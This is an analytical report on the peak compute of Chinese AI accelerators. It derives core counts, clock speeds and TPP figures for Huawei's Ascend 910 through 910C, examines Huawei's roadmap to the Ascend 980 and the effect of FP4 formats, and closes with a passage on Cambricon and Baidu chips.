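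CSET's figure for clock speed also combines two much larger changes, a gain from a faster clock and a loss from having fewer cores. To reach 400 TFLOPS with 25 cores, the 910B must run at about 1.84 GHz. If the 320-TFLOPS model of the 910 has 32 active cores, it runs at about 1.22 GHz. Raising the clock from 1.22 to 1.84 GHz with the same number of cores would have added about 160 TFLOPS, lifting the matrix peak from 320 to about 482. Going from 32 cores to 25 then removes about 105 TFLOPS, which brings the peak down to 376.

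Raising the clock speed increases performance without adding cores, which suits a company with limited access to advanced manufacturing. It also raises power consumption, usually by a larger percentage than speed, because circuits need a higher voltage to switch faster. This limits how far a designer can raise the clock speed.

### Why the 910B has fewer cores

The first generation has 30 to 32 active cores and the second has 20 to 25. CSET offered two explanations, both of which start from the limits of SMIC's 7 nm process:

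- Huawei kept a die with 32 cores, but SMIC's yield was so poor that only 20 to 25 of them worked well enough to switch on.
- Huawei designed a smaller die with fewer cores, so that SMIC could get more chips out of each wafer.

CSET calculated that removing six cores from the compute die of the first 910, with no other change, would let a wafer hold 131 dies instead of 120, a gain of 9 percent. The die measures 456 mm² and each core takes up 5.7 mm², so the smaller die would measure 422 mm². CSET warned that the real calculation was less simple because Huawei had also added a large amount of memory to the chip.

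Die photographs from an analyst who publishes as Kurnalsalts contradict both explanations as CSET stated them. Tom's Hardware reports the measurements. The 910B's compute die is 666 mm², 46 percent larger than the 910's, so Huawei did not save wafer space by shrinking it. The die appears to have 25 cores in total, rather than 32 with some switched off.

Yield can still explain the differences among 910B models. A die with 25 cores can be sold with 25, 24 or 20 of them active, depending on how many have defects. CSET noticed that Huawei's documents first listed the 910B1 with 25 active cores and later with 24. Giving up one core can make many more dies saleable. If each core had a 97 percent chance of working, independently of the others, 47 percent of dies would have all 25 cores intact, but 83 percent would have at least 24. (The 97 percent is invented for the example.)

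The drop from 32 cores to 25 was a design decision, and the other contents of the die help to explain it. Huawei enlarged the shared cache from 32 to 192 megabytes, added the second vector unit, and gave the matrix units circuits for 32-bit numbers, which the first generation had lacked. *Ascend to Science* lists the 910B at 73.7 TFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, a quarter of its FP16 rate. All three changes take up silicon without increasing the FP16 matrix peak.

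Tom's Hardware thought Huawei was unlikely to have accepted fewer cores in exchange for better ones, and considered a less dense manufacturing process the more plausible reason for the larger die. The 32-bit circuits and the extra vector unit show that the cores did change, so the process cannot be the only reason. CSET's broader point still holds in a weaker form, since a designer with a denser process could have fit the cache, the new circuits and all 32 cores on a die of the same size.

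### The matrix units alone

The simplest way to compare the generations is to leave the vector units out. *Ascend to Science*, by researchers at the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, does this for one model of each. Its table gives core counts and peaks but no clock speeds. Dividing each peak by the number of cores and by 8,192 gives the clock:

| Chip | Cores per die | Implied clock | Matrix peak per die |
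|---|---|---|---|
| 910A (first generation) | 32 | about 1.0 GHz | 256 TFLOPS |
| 910B | 20 | 1.80 GHz | 294.9 TFLOPS |
| 910C | 25 | 1.85 GHz | 378.9 TFLOPS |

For the 910B, for example, 20 × 8,192 × 1.8 billion cycles per second gives 294.9 trillion operations per second. The first generation's implied clock is close to the 1.0 GHz that TechInsights lists.

The table's vector figures are a separate check on the two later clock speeds. A 2,048-bit vector unit handles 64 32-bit numbers at a time, so it performs 128 operations per cycle, counting each multiply-add as two. The listed peaks of 9.2 TFLOPS for the 910B's 40 vector units and 11.8 TFLOPS for the 50 on a 910C die therefore imply clock speeds of 1.80 and 1.84 GHz.

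This also confirms a correction CSET made to Huawei's figures. Huawei's documents gave the 910B3 a clock of 1.65 GHz and a peak of 313 TFLOPS, which are inconsistent, and CSET concluded that the clock was a misprint for 1.8 GHz. At 1.8 GHz, 20 cores have a matrix peak of 294.9 TFLOPS and a vector peak of 18.4 TFLOPS, for a total of 313. The 910B in *Ascend to Science* is therefore almost certainly a 910B3, or a chip with the same settings.

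The peak performance of a Huawei die has barely risen since 2022. The fastest 910B had 25 cores, ran at about 1.84 GHz and had a matrix peak of 376 TFLOPS, within 1 percent of a 910C die. The table shows a 28 percent gain per die from the 910B to the 910C, but it compares a 910B with 20 active cores with a 910C that has 25 per die.

### Two dies in the 910C

The 910C outperforms the best 910B because Huawei packaged two compute dies side by side. TSMC made many of these dies. Each die has a matrix peak of 378.9 TFLOPS, which gives the chip about 758. Adding the vector units brings the total to 805 TFLOPS, which matches Tom's Hardware's rounded figure of up to 800.

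Other publications give or imply lower peaks for the same chip:

- Engineers at Huawei wrote a program for one of the main calculations in language models. In describing it, Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AMLA*, report 614 TFLOPS and say that this is 86.8 percent of the theoretical maximum. The maximum must then be about 707.
- *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that each chip read prompts at 5,655 tokens per second, or 3.76 per TFLOPS. Dividing one by the other gives an INT8 peak of 1,504 trillion operations per second, or 752 TFLOPS in FP16.
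- SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* credits a system of 384 chips with 300 PFLOPS in BF16, or 781 TFLOPS per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 780.

The formula reproduces all of these figures with small changes in its terms:

| Cores per die | Clock | Two dies, matrix units only | Two dies, matrix and vector units |
|---|---|---|---|
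| 24 | 1.80 GHz | 708 TFLOPS | 752 TFLOPS |
| 25 | 1.80 GHz | 737 TFLOPS | 783 TFLOPS |
| 25 | 1.85 GHz | 758 TFLOPS | 805 TFLOPS |

The 707 TFLOPS figure from *AMLA* matches 24 cores without their vector units, and the 752 TFLOPS figure matches the same 24 cores with them. So Huawei's engineers used both counting methods in papers published within months of each other. The 780 TFLOPS figure matches 25 cores at 1.8 GHz with vector units included, but this is weaker evidence because the figure is derived from 300 PFLOPS, a rounded number for a whole system.

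#### 24 or 25 cores

The evidence for 24 active cores per die is stronger. Both papers by Huawei's engineers give that number. Huawei's *图内AI Core和Vector Core全局核数配置*, a programming guide to dividing a chip's cores between tasks, includes a sample configuration file with 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores, though the guide covers several product lines and the sample may describe a 910B. *Ascend to Science* lists 25 cores and 50 vector units per 910C die in a table, but uses 48 vector units when it describes a physics simulation run on 910C chips.

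Each 910C die probably has 25 cores, like the 910B die in photographs, and Huawei probably disables one core per die in most or all of the chips it ships. If so, these chips have a peak of about 752 TFLOPS, 6 percent below the advertised 800. Huawei may also sell a faster model with all cores active, as it planned to do with the 910B1.

CSET found a larger discrepancy in the documents. Huawei first listed the fastest 910C with 50 cores and later with 24, the same number as the 910B1. CSET inferred that Huawei had meant to double the 910B's performance but then cut the 910C back to the 910B's level, perhaps because of manufacturing problems.

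The two-die design is a better explanation. Two complete dies have 50 cores, and one die has 24 active cores. Huawei seems to have switched from listing the cores in the package to listing those on each die, and to have given up one core per die at about the same time. This fits the way Huawei's engineers use the chip in the CloudMatrix384 system, where they assign parts of a language model to individual dies and so need to know how many cores each die has. Tom's Hardware had made a similar mistake when it saw a photograph of one compute die and took the 910C for a single-die chip, though it later corrected itself. If this explanation is right, Huawei did ship the doubled chip that CSET thought it had abandoned, with 48 active cores instead of the 50 first listed.

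#### Which peak to use

Whether the vector units should count toward the peak depends on what the figure is used for. *Parallel Scan on Ascend AI Accelerators* (2025) describes the 910B's matrix and vector units as separate cores that can exchange data only through the shared cache or the main memory. Liao and colleagues describe the same arrangement in the 910C. A program reaches the combined peak only if it keeps both kinds of core busy with arithmetic at once. For large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in AI models, 708 or 758 TFLOPS is the more useful figure because they depend on the matrix units alone.

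TPP, the US export-control measure, includes the vector units, so the 910C's TPP is 800 × 16, or 12,800. Huawei still uses the combined method for its newer products. Lockwood, who maintains public reference notes on AI hardware, finds it in the white paper for the Ascend 950PR, the 910C's successor.

The two methods differ by only about 6 percent, which matters little over a long period but a good deal when comparing neighbouring generations, where the whole improvement may be 20 percent.

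### Growth from 2019 to 2025

From the 256-TFLOPS version of the 910 to the 910C with all 50 cores active, the matrix peak per package rose from 256 to 758 TFLOPS, or 2.96 times. The terms of the formula divide the increase as follows:

| Term | 2019 | 2025 | Effect on the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per cycle per core | 8,192 | 8,192 | × 1.00 |
| Cores per die | 32 | 25 | × 0.78 |
| Clock speed | 1.0 GHz | 1.85 GHz | × 1.85 |
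| Dies per package | 1 | 2 | × 2.00 |

These factors multiply to 2.89. The remaining 2 percent comes from the first chip, for which the formula gives 262 TFLOPS and the published figure is 256.

Peak performance per die rose to about 1.5 times its original level in six years, entirely because of a faster clock and despite the loss of cores. Adding a second die doubled the peak per package. The average growth was about 20 percent a year per package, but less than 7 percent a year per die.

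Those rates are favorable to Huawei because they compare the slowest published version of the 910 with the fastest version of the 910C. Measured from the 320-TFLOPS model, performance rose by a factor of 2.4 per package, or about 15 percent a year, and by a factor of only 1.18 per die. If the 910C has 24 active cores per die and runs at 1.8 GHz, that annual rate per package falls to 14 percent. The end date matters less. Huawei's engineers describe the 910C as a flagship of 2024, while Tom's Hardware dates it to the first quarter of 2025. Ending the period in 2024 adds three to four percentage points to the annual rate per package.

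The improvement also came in two steps. Between 2019 and 2022, Huawei redesigned the die for a higher clock and raised the best matrix peak from 320 to 376 TFLOPS. Between 2022 and 2025, it left the die's peak almost unchanged and doubled the number of dies in the package. The second step gave a much larger gain, but each 910C needs two good compute dies where a 910B needs one, so the total peak throughput Huawei can ship from a fixed supply of dies stays about the same.

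## Huawei's published plan to 2029 and the effect of number formats

Between 2019 and 2025, Huawei raised its chips' peak performance mainly by using a faster clock and adding a second die. Its plan for 2026 to 2029 is more ambitious and would roughly double peak performance each year. Part of the planned increase comes from more arithmetic capacity and part from counting operations on numbers with fewer bits. The published figures are detailed enough to separate the two.

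### The 2025 roadmap and its 2026 revision

Huawei published the first version of its plan in September 2025, when Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, gave the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* at the company's annual conference in Shanghai. Xu (2025) promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with twice the compute of the last. David Wang, another rotating chairman, presented a revised plan in September 2026, in a keynote that Huawei lists as *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation*.

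The suffixes in the chips' names indicate their intended work: PR stands for prefill and recommendation, and DT for decode and training. The speed of prefill, when a language model reads the prompt, depends mostly on arithmetic. Memory speed matters more during decode, when the model writes its answer one token at a time. The table gives each chip's peak PFLOPS, with FP8 before the slash and FP4 after it.

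| Chip | Plan of September 2025 | Plan of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1 / 2, first quarter of 2026 | in use |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 / 2, fourth quarter of 2026 | in use |
| Ascend 960DT | 2 / 4, fourth quarter of 2027 (as a single 960) | 2 / 4, first quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | – | 2 / 8, third quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | 4 / 8, fourth quarter of 2028 | 3.6 / 14, 2028 |
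| Ascend 980 | – | 7.2 / 28, 2029 |

*华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report of Wang's speech, puts the 960DT three quarters ahead of schedule and the 960PR one quarter ahead. The 960PR's FP4 peak is twice what the 2025 plan implied, as Shilov (2026) noted in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. For the 970, Huawei raised its FP4 target from 8 to 14 PFLOPS but lowered its FP8 target from 4 to 3.6 PFLOPS. Xu had said in 2025 that the company was still working out some of that chip's specifications, so the earlier FP8 target was provisional.

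The 960's peaks agree with Huawei's totals for its SuperPoDs, systems of hundreds or thousands of Ascend chips that work as one machine. The press release *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (newswit, 2026) lists the 4,096-chip Atlas 960E at 8 EFLOPS in FP8 and 16 in FP4. An EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS, so each chip contributes 1.95 and 3.9 PFLOPS, which match the 960DT's peaks within rounding. A larger system of 15,488 chips reaches 120 EFLOPS, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). That is 7.7 PFLOPS per chip, which matches only the 960PR's peak in FP4. The 2025 plan gave 60 EFLOPS for the same number of chips.

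The peaks for the 970 and 980 are less certain because they come only from the roadmap. In 杨's account, Wang gave the years and said that compute would keep doubling, helped by a design approach Huawei calls the τ (tau) law. On the roadmap, the 970 falls slightly short of doubling, with 1.8 times the 960PR's FP8 peak and 1.75 times its FP4 peak. The 980 then doubles both of the 970's peaks. Peddie (2026), an industry analyst, cautioned in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of the announced numbers still need a datasheet.

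*Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) and other reports of the conference led with the nine months that Huawei had cut from the 960DT's schedule, but complete systems will arrive one quarter early at most. Xu had already promised a 960 SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2027. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) reports that the air-cooled version will go on sale in the third quarter of that year and the liquid-cooled version in the fourth.

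### The 950 chips in use

Both versions of the 950 have reached users. The best evidence for the 950PR is a set of tests that two SemiAnalysis analysts ran on a real chip, published in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026). Huawei Cloud tied a product launch earlier in 2026 to the 950DT, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei Cloud targets Agentic AI race with Ascend 950DT*. By early December, the Chinese AI developer MiniMax was reporting speeds for its M4 model on the 950DT (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). An outside company has therefore run a large model on the chip within the quarter Xu had named, but this is little evidence of how many chips Huawei has delivered.

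The systems are past the prototype stage. In July 2026 Huawei showed an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 1,024 chips, which 董 lists at 1 EFLOPS in FP8 and 2 in FP4. That works out to 0.98 and 1.95 PFLOPS per chip, in line with the roadmap. By September, Huawei was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), a company summary of a press session.

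Reports disagree about which chip is used in the more than 1,000 SuperPoDs that Huawei has deployed. 董 wrote that they were based on the 950, but 杨 and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) both say they use the older 910C. 杨 says separately that 950 systems have entered commercial use at scale. The 910C is more plausible because Huawei had already deployed more than 300 of the 910C systems a year earlier, while it had only just begun to sell the 950 systems.

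### A step down from the 910C

The 950 has a higher headline peak than its predecessor: 2 PFLOPS against 0.8. But the first number is in FP4 and the second in FP16. Measured in TPP, which adjusts for bit length, the order reverses:

- Ascend 910C: 800 TFLOPS × 16 bits = 12,800
- Ascend 950: 1,000 TFLOPS × 8 bits = 8,000, or 2,000 TFLOPS × 4 bits = 8,000

On this measure the 950 is 37.5 percent below the 910C. If most 910Cs ship with 24 active cores per die, their peak is about 752 TFLOPS, and the 950 is still a third below that. The 950 is also about a third lower at 8 bits, with 1,000 trillion FP8 operations per second compared with about 1,500 trillion INT8 operations per second for the 910C.

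The FP16 peak could in principle change this, because TPP uses whichever format gives the highest result. Xu said the new chips support FP16 and BF16 but gave no peak for either. The 950's TPP would exceed 8,000 only if its FP16 peak exceeded 500 TFLOPS. Matching the 910C would require 800 TFLOPS, which would make the 950's FP8 rate only 1.25 times its FP16 rate, instead of the usual 2. A TPP well above 8,000 is therefore unlikely, but the 950's FP16 peak of 500 TFLOPS is inferred from the usual ratio.

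Shan and Patel's tests show that the chip has less capacity because it has fewer active cores than a 910C. They measured how long the chip took to follow a chain of memory addresses as they spread the task over more vector cores. The time rose to 182 nanoseconds with 56 blocks of work and jumped to 391 with 64, because the last blocks had to wait for a second round. The chip therefore had 56 active vector cores. It has two vector cores for each matrix core, so this fits its listed 28 matrix cores. When they timed each core separately, the results fell into two groups, which match two compute dies. A 910C also has two compute dies, but it has 48 or 50 matrix cores.

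With 28 cores of the old design, each performing 8,192 FP16 operations per cycle at the 910C's clock of 1.85 GHz, the matrix units would reach about 424 TFLOPS in FP16 and 849 in FP8. Reaching 1 PFLOPS in FP8 would take 33 such cores or a clock of 2.18 GHz. The tested chip may be one of the slower models. Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT with different core counts, cache sizes and memory. They attribute this to a shortage of parts that meet the full specification, though they suspect some of the variants exist only in software or for testing. The dies are also smaller than the 910C's, for reasons related to SMIC's process.

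Huawei's own performance projections support this. According to Xu, the full Atlas 950 SuperPoD will train models 17 times as fast as the 910C version. It has 8,192 chips, 21.3 times as many as the older system's 384, so each 950DT would train at about 80 percent of the speed of a 910C. Larger systems lose more time to communication, so this figure doesn't measure the chip alone. Still, speed per chip would fall even though the 950DT has faster memory and links than the 910C and supports FP8 natively, which the 910C does not.

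Huawei gave up some arithmetic throughput but improved other features. Xu listed stronger vector units, finer-grained memory access and 2.5 times the interconnect bandwidth. The company also makes its own high-bandwidth memory for the 950.

### MXFP4, HiF8 and HiF4

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. In the usual layout, with one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Most numbers in a language model are much smaller than these and vary widely in size, so a chip needs a way to rescale them.

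The MX (microscaling) formats, an industry standard from 2023, do this for blocks of 32 numbers, which share one 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. Suppose a block contains 0.011, 0.030 and 0.047, with 0.047 the largest value. The chip uses a scale of 1/128. Dividing by the scale gives about 1.41, 3.84 and 6.02, which round to 1.5, 4 and 6. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.0117, 0.0313 and 0.0469. The first is off by about 7 percent and the last by less than 1 percent. The shared scale adds a quarter of a bit per number, so MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits and MXFP8 takes 8.25.

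HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format, varies the split between exponent and mantissa bits with the size of the number, whereas standard FP8 fixes it. Numbers near 1 get three mantissa bits, and very large or very small ones get only one, which leaves more bits for the exponent. Huawei's white paper, *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (2024), gives HiF8 a range of 38 powers of two, against 40 for FP16.

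Xu said that HiF8 has "a precision level close to FP16", but only its range is close: HiF8 has at most three mantissa bits, while FP16 has ten. A wide range helps in training because gradients, the small corrections applied to a model's weights, can be many thousands of times smaller than the weights. With HiF8, a developer can use one 8-bit format throughout instead of switching between a more precise version of FP8 and one with a wider range.

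HiF4, which Huawei is introducing with the 960, shares scaling information within each block of 64 numbers. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026), a paper by Huawei's engineers, describes 32 bits of scaling data per block, which encode a main scale for the whole block and small adjustments for groups of eight and of four numbers. HiF4 averages 4.5 bits per number, about 6 percent more memory than MXFP4, but an unusually large value causes less error in the rest of its block. Xu claimed that HiF4 is more precise than other 4-bit formats on the market.

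None of these formats changes a chip's published peak. The 950's 1 PFLOPS applies equally to FP8, MXFP8 and HiF8. A format's design affects how often developers can use it without making the model worse, and therefore how much of the peak is useful in practice.

### Why FP4 pulls away from FP8

The FP4 peak is twice the FP8 peak on the 950 and 960DT, four times as high on the 960PR, and about 3.9 times as high on the 970 and 980.

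The usual 2:1 ratio of FP4 to FP8 throughput matches what the wires can carry, but the multipliers could support a higher ratio. A multiplication in the more precise version of FP8 takes 16 digit products, while FP4 needs only four because each number has two digits to multiply. The multiplier circuits for one FP8 operation could therefore handle about four FP4 operations if the chip could supply the numbers and add up the results.

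The arithmetic of a matrix unit shows what this costs. Take a unit that multiplies a 16-by-16 block of FP16 numbers by another in each cycle, as in the older Ascend cores:

| Format | Blocks multiplied per cycle | Multiply-accumulates | Bits read | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16×16 by 16×16 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 256 |
| FP8 | 16×32 by 32×16 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 256 |
| FP4, twice the FP8 rate | 16×64 by 64×16 | 16,384 | 8,192 | 256 |
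| FP4, four times the FP8 rate | 16×64 by 64×32 | 32,768 | 12,288 | 512 |

In this example, the last step takes 50 percent more input wiring and twice as many circuits to hold the running totals. Huawei may have chosen other dimensions, but any design with a ratio of 4 needs extra silicon that doesn't increase FP8 or FP16 throughput. This takes much less silicon than doubling the whole matrix unit, so when silicon is scarce, adding FP4 capacity is the way to raise a headline peak that uses the least of it.

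Nvidia made the same choice earlier. Its first Blackwell chips had a dense peak of 10 PFLOPS in FP4 and 5 in FP8. Blackwell Ultra, which followed in 2025, raised FP4 to 15 and left FP8 at 5, for a ratio of 3. Nvidia made room partly by cutting back the circuits for 64-bit and INT8 arithmetic. Huawei is therefore following the market leader in its use of FP4, which is not peculiar to companies under export controls.

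### What the headline growth consists of

The extra FP4 circuits also raise a chip's TPP, so the next table lists both the legal figure and the highest value among formats of 8 bits or more. For comparison, the H100's TPP is 15,832.

| Chip | TPP | TPP without FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 4,096–5,120 | 4,096–5,120 |
| Ascend 910B | 4,480–6,400 | 4,480–6,400 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 12,800 |
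| Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 960DT | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Ascend 960PR | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| Ascend 970 | 56,000 | 28,800 |
| Ascend 980 | 112,000 | 57,600 |

Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents in two ways, by 8-bit peak performance and by TPP. The two counts agree for most chips but diverge from the 960PR on. The 960PR counts as 1.0 H100-equivalents by 8-bit peak and 2.0 by TPP, and the 980 as 3.6 and 7.1. Estimates of China's total computing power from 2027 onward will therefore differ by a factor of nearly two, depending on the measure used.

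The rise from the 910C's 0.8 PFLOPS in FP16 to the 970's 14 PFLOPS in FP4 is a factor of 17.5. Three factors account for it:

**rise in headline peak = growth in 8-bit throughput, adjusted for bit length × effect of shorter numbers × effect of extra FP4 units**

The adjusted throughput rises from 0.8 × 16 to 3.6 × 8, a factor of 2.25. Going from 16 bits to 4 multiplies the number of operations by 4 for the same adjusted throughput. The extra units account for a factor of 1.94, which is the FP4 peak of 14 divided by twice the FP8 peak, or 7.2. The product of these three factors is 17.5.

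| From the 910C to the | Headline rise | Adjusted 8-bit throughput | Shorter numbers | Extra FP4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 4 | 1 |
| Ascend 960DT | 5 | 1.25 | 4 | 1 |
| Ascend 960PR | 10 | 1.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Ascend 970 | 17.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 1.94 |
| Ascend 980 | 35 | 4.5 | 4 | 1.94 |

The 1.94 would probably be 2 without rounding. Huawei may have rounded both FP4 peaks down, since four times 3.6 is 14.4 and four times 7.2 is 28.8.

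On a logarithmic scale, where the three factors add up to the total, shorter numbers account for nearly half of the increase to the 970, general arithmetic capacity for a little over a quarter, and extra FP4 units for the rest. Unlike the factor of 4 from shorter numbers, the extra units are real hardware, but they benefit only programs that compute in FP4. A developer who works in 8 bits would get 2.25 times the adjusted throughput of a 910C, or 2.4 times its INT8 rate if 24 cores per die are active. To provide even that, Huawei will need more silicon in each package, a denser process, stacked logic dies, or some mix of these.

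### Planned and past growth

From the 950 in 2026 to the 980 in 2029, peak FP8 performance is due to rise by a factor of 7.2 and peak FP4 performance by a factor of 14. These increases average a factor of 1.93 a year in FP8 and 2.41 a year in FP4.

The starting point flatters the plan, because the 950 is weaker than the chip before it. Measured from the 910C, and adjusted for bit length, growth looks quite different:

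| Period | Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 910 (2019) to 910C (2025) | FP16 matrix peak | 1.20 times |
| 950 (2026) to 980 (2029) | FP4 peak | 2.41 times |
| 950 (2026) to 980 (2029) | FP8 peak | 1.93 times |
| 910C (2025) to 980 (2029) | TPP without FP4 | 1.46 times |
| 910C (early 2025) to 960DT (early 2027) | TPP without FP4 | 1.12 times |

The growth rates also depend on the release dates. Huawei released the 950PR early in 2026 and has not said which quarter the 980 will come out. If it comes out at the end of 2029, the interval is closer to 3.75 years, and growth from the 950 falls to about 1.7 times a year in FP8 and 2.0 in FP4.

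Growth of 46 percent a year from the 910C to the 980 would still be more than twice the past rate, but almost all of it would come at the end of the period. The 960DT, the next chip due, has only 25 percent more adjusted throughput than the 910C from two years earlier. That is growth of 12 percent a year, slower than Huawei managed between 2019 and 2025. The remaining factor of 3.6 would have to come in under three years from the 970 and the 980, the two chips with the least published evidence.

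Huawei's record on the plan so far is mixed but respectable. The 950 arrived roughly on time with the peaks that Xu had announced, and the company has moved the 960 to an earlier date. But it has already cut the 970's FP8 target by 10 percent, two years before the chip is due. The same revision raised the 970's FP4 target by 75 percent, and that headline figure drew more attention than the FP8 cut.

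### 4-bit peaks in inference

A chip's FP4 peak is relevant to running a trained model only when both the weights and the activations, the intermediate results that flow through the model, are in 4 bits. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights in MXFP4. They can run on the H100, which has no FP4 circuits, because software converts the weights to a longer format before multiplying. Storing the weights in 4 bits saves memory and memory traffic but does not reduce the arithmetic. Activations are harder to represent in 4 bits than weights because a few of them are often far larger than the rest.

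Even then, developers usually keep some of the work in longer formats, especially the attention step, in which a model relates each part of a text to the others. If a model did 70 percent of its operations in FP4 and 30 percent in FP8, a chip with peaks of 4 PFLOPS in FP4 and 2 in FP8 would average at most 3.1 PFLOPS. Doubling the FP4 peak to the 960PR's 8 PFLOPS would raise that average to 4.2, a gain of 37 percent, because the FP8 operations would then take up most of the time.

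These gains apply mainly to prefill, where the arithmetic units are the bottleneck. Huawei has accordingly put the extra FP4 units in the 960PR, which is meant for prefill. The 960DT lacks them but will have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second, 2.4 times that of the 950, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

MiniMax's results show that a chip can reach competitive decode speeds despite a much lower peak. Downing reports 1,589 tokens, or pieces of text, per second per chip for M4 on the 950DT, which MiniMax says matches rival models on Nvidia's GB300. The GB300 uses Blackwell Ultra chips, whose dense FP4 peak is 7.5 times the 950DT's. The results do not show that the two chips are equal, because the comparison is between different models and some of M4's speed comes from its design. MiniMax also moved part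 of the model's working memory to solid-state drives to get around the limited HBM.

Xu's projections fit this pattern. With 21.3 times as many chips as the 910C system, the full Atlas 950 SuperPoD should generate text 26.5 times as fast, a gain of 24 percent per chip. The headline peak rose 150 percent, and memory bandwidth rose 25 percent.

### 4-bit peaks in training

Training is less tolerant of short numbers, because rounding errors can build up over millions of small updates. FP8 training is well established. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model largely in FP8 in 2024. Training in 4 bits is newer but has worked at substantial scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper by Nvidia researchers, describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens using a 4-bit format. The model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge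 and reasoning, compared with 62.62 percent when trained in FP8.

NVFP4, Nvidia's own 4-bit format, uses blocks of 16 numbers and a finer scale than MXFP4. The researchers still had to keep roughly 15 percent of the model's main layers in 16 bits and take extra steps to limit rounding errors. In a separate comparison using an 8-billion-parameter model, training in MXFP4 took 36 percent more data to match the result with NVFP4.

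That last finding applies to the 950, whose 4-bit format is MXFP4. If a chip runs MXFP4 at twice its FP8 speed but training needs 36 percent more data, training finishes about 1.5 times as fast as in FP8. Keeping some layers in longer formats reduces the gain further. HiF4 could reduce that loss on the 960. Even then, the 960DT can train in 4-bit formats at no more than twice its FP8 rate, because Huawei has put the extra FP4 units in the PR version.

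## Chips and plans of the other Chinese designers

Huawei has published a peak for every Ascend chip it plans through 2029. The other Chinese designers publish much less, and several give no peak at all for their newest chips. Public databases fill only part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* covers more than 180 accelerators, but it takes its figures mainly from datasheets and leaves many fields empty. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) also draws on research papers and the trade press. Its data table, *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers*, cites news articles for Baidu's second chip and for Biren's chips, so a reporter's mistake can end up in the technical literature.

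### Cambricon

Cambricon's first data-centre chip, the MLU100 of 2018, used TSMC's 16 nm process. WikiChip Fuse's *Cambricon Reaches for the Cloud With a Custom AI Accelerator* lists its FP16 peak as 64 TFLOPS at 1 GHz and 83.2 TFLOPS in a faster mode at 1.3 GHz. The two figures agree with the peak formula because they rise in proportion to the clock speed.

The MLU290 followed in January 2021. Kang (2021), in *Cambricon's first AI training chip starts mass production with TSMC's 7nm process*, reported that it has 46 billion transistors and four times the peak performance of its 16 nm predecessor, the MLU270. ZOMI Course, an online course on AI hardware, lists peaks of 512 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 256 trillion in INT16, a 16-bit whole-number format, but no floating-point peak. TPP also counts whole-number arithmetic, so the MLU290's TPP is 4,096, the same as that of the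 slowest version of Huawei's first Ascend 910. TSMC made both chips at 7 nm.

Cambricon's next chip had lower peak performance. ZOMI Course lists the MLU370-X8 at 256 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 96 TFLOPS in FP16 and BF16, halving the TPP to 2,048. Cambricon still had access to TSMC, so export controls do not explain the drop. The newer card could do floating-point arithmetic, which most training software uses, and Cambricon aimed it at a cheaper part of the market.

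The United States put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022. Its current flagship, the Siyuan 590, has no official peak compute figure, and ZOMI Course doesn't list one. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) estimates that the 590 is 15 to 20 percent faster than the MLU290 because it has better memory and more compute units. If that gain applies to the 16-bit peak, the 590 would reach about 294 to 307 TFLOPS.

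The same estimate looks better if the comparison is limited to floating-point formats. A 590 at 300 TFLOPS would be about three times as fast as the MLU370-X8, which reaches 96 TFLOPS. TrendForce does not name a format for its estimate, but a buyer who trains models in BF16 would care more about the floating-point comparison.

The two sources also disagree on the foundry. ZOMI Course dates the 590 to 2023 and lists TSMC's 7 nm process. TrendForce believes SMIC makes it on the N+2 process and began volume production in the third quarter of 2024. Both could be right if Cambricon designed the chip for TSMC and later moved it to SMIC. The successor, the 690, was still in testing in December 2025, and TrendForce thought mass production might slip to the second half of 2026.

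### Baidu

Samsung made Baidu's first Kunlun chip on a 14 nm process. Reuther and colleagues' data table lists it at 64 TFLOPS in FP16. The same table lists the second generation, a 7 nm chip from 2021, at 192 TFLOPS, while TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) lists it at 128.

The two peak figures for Baidu's second chip, 192 and 128, are exactly three times and twice the first chip's 64. Baidu advertised the second chip as two to three times as fast as the first, so someone probably got 192 by multiplying the first chip's peak by three. The safer figure to use is 128.

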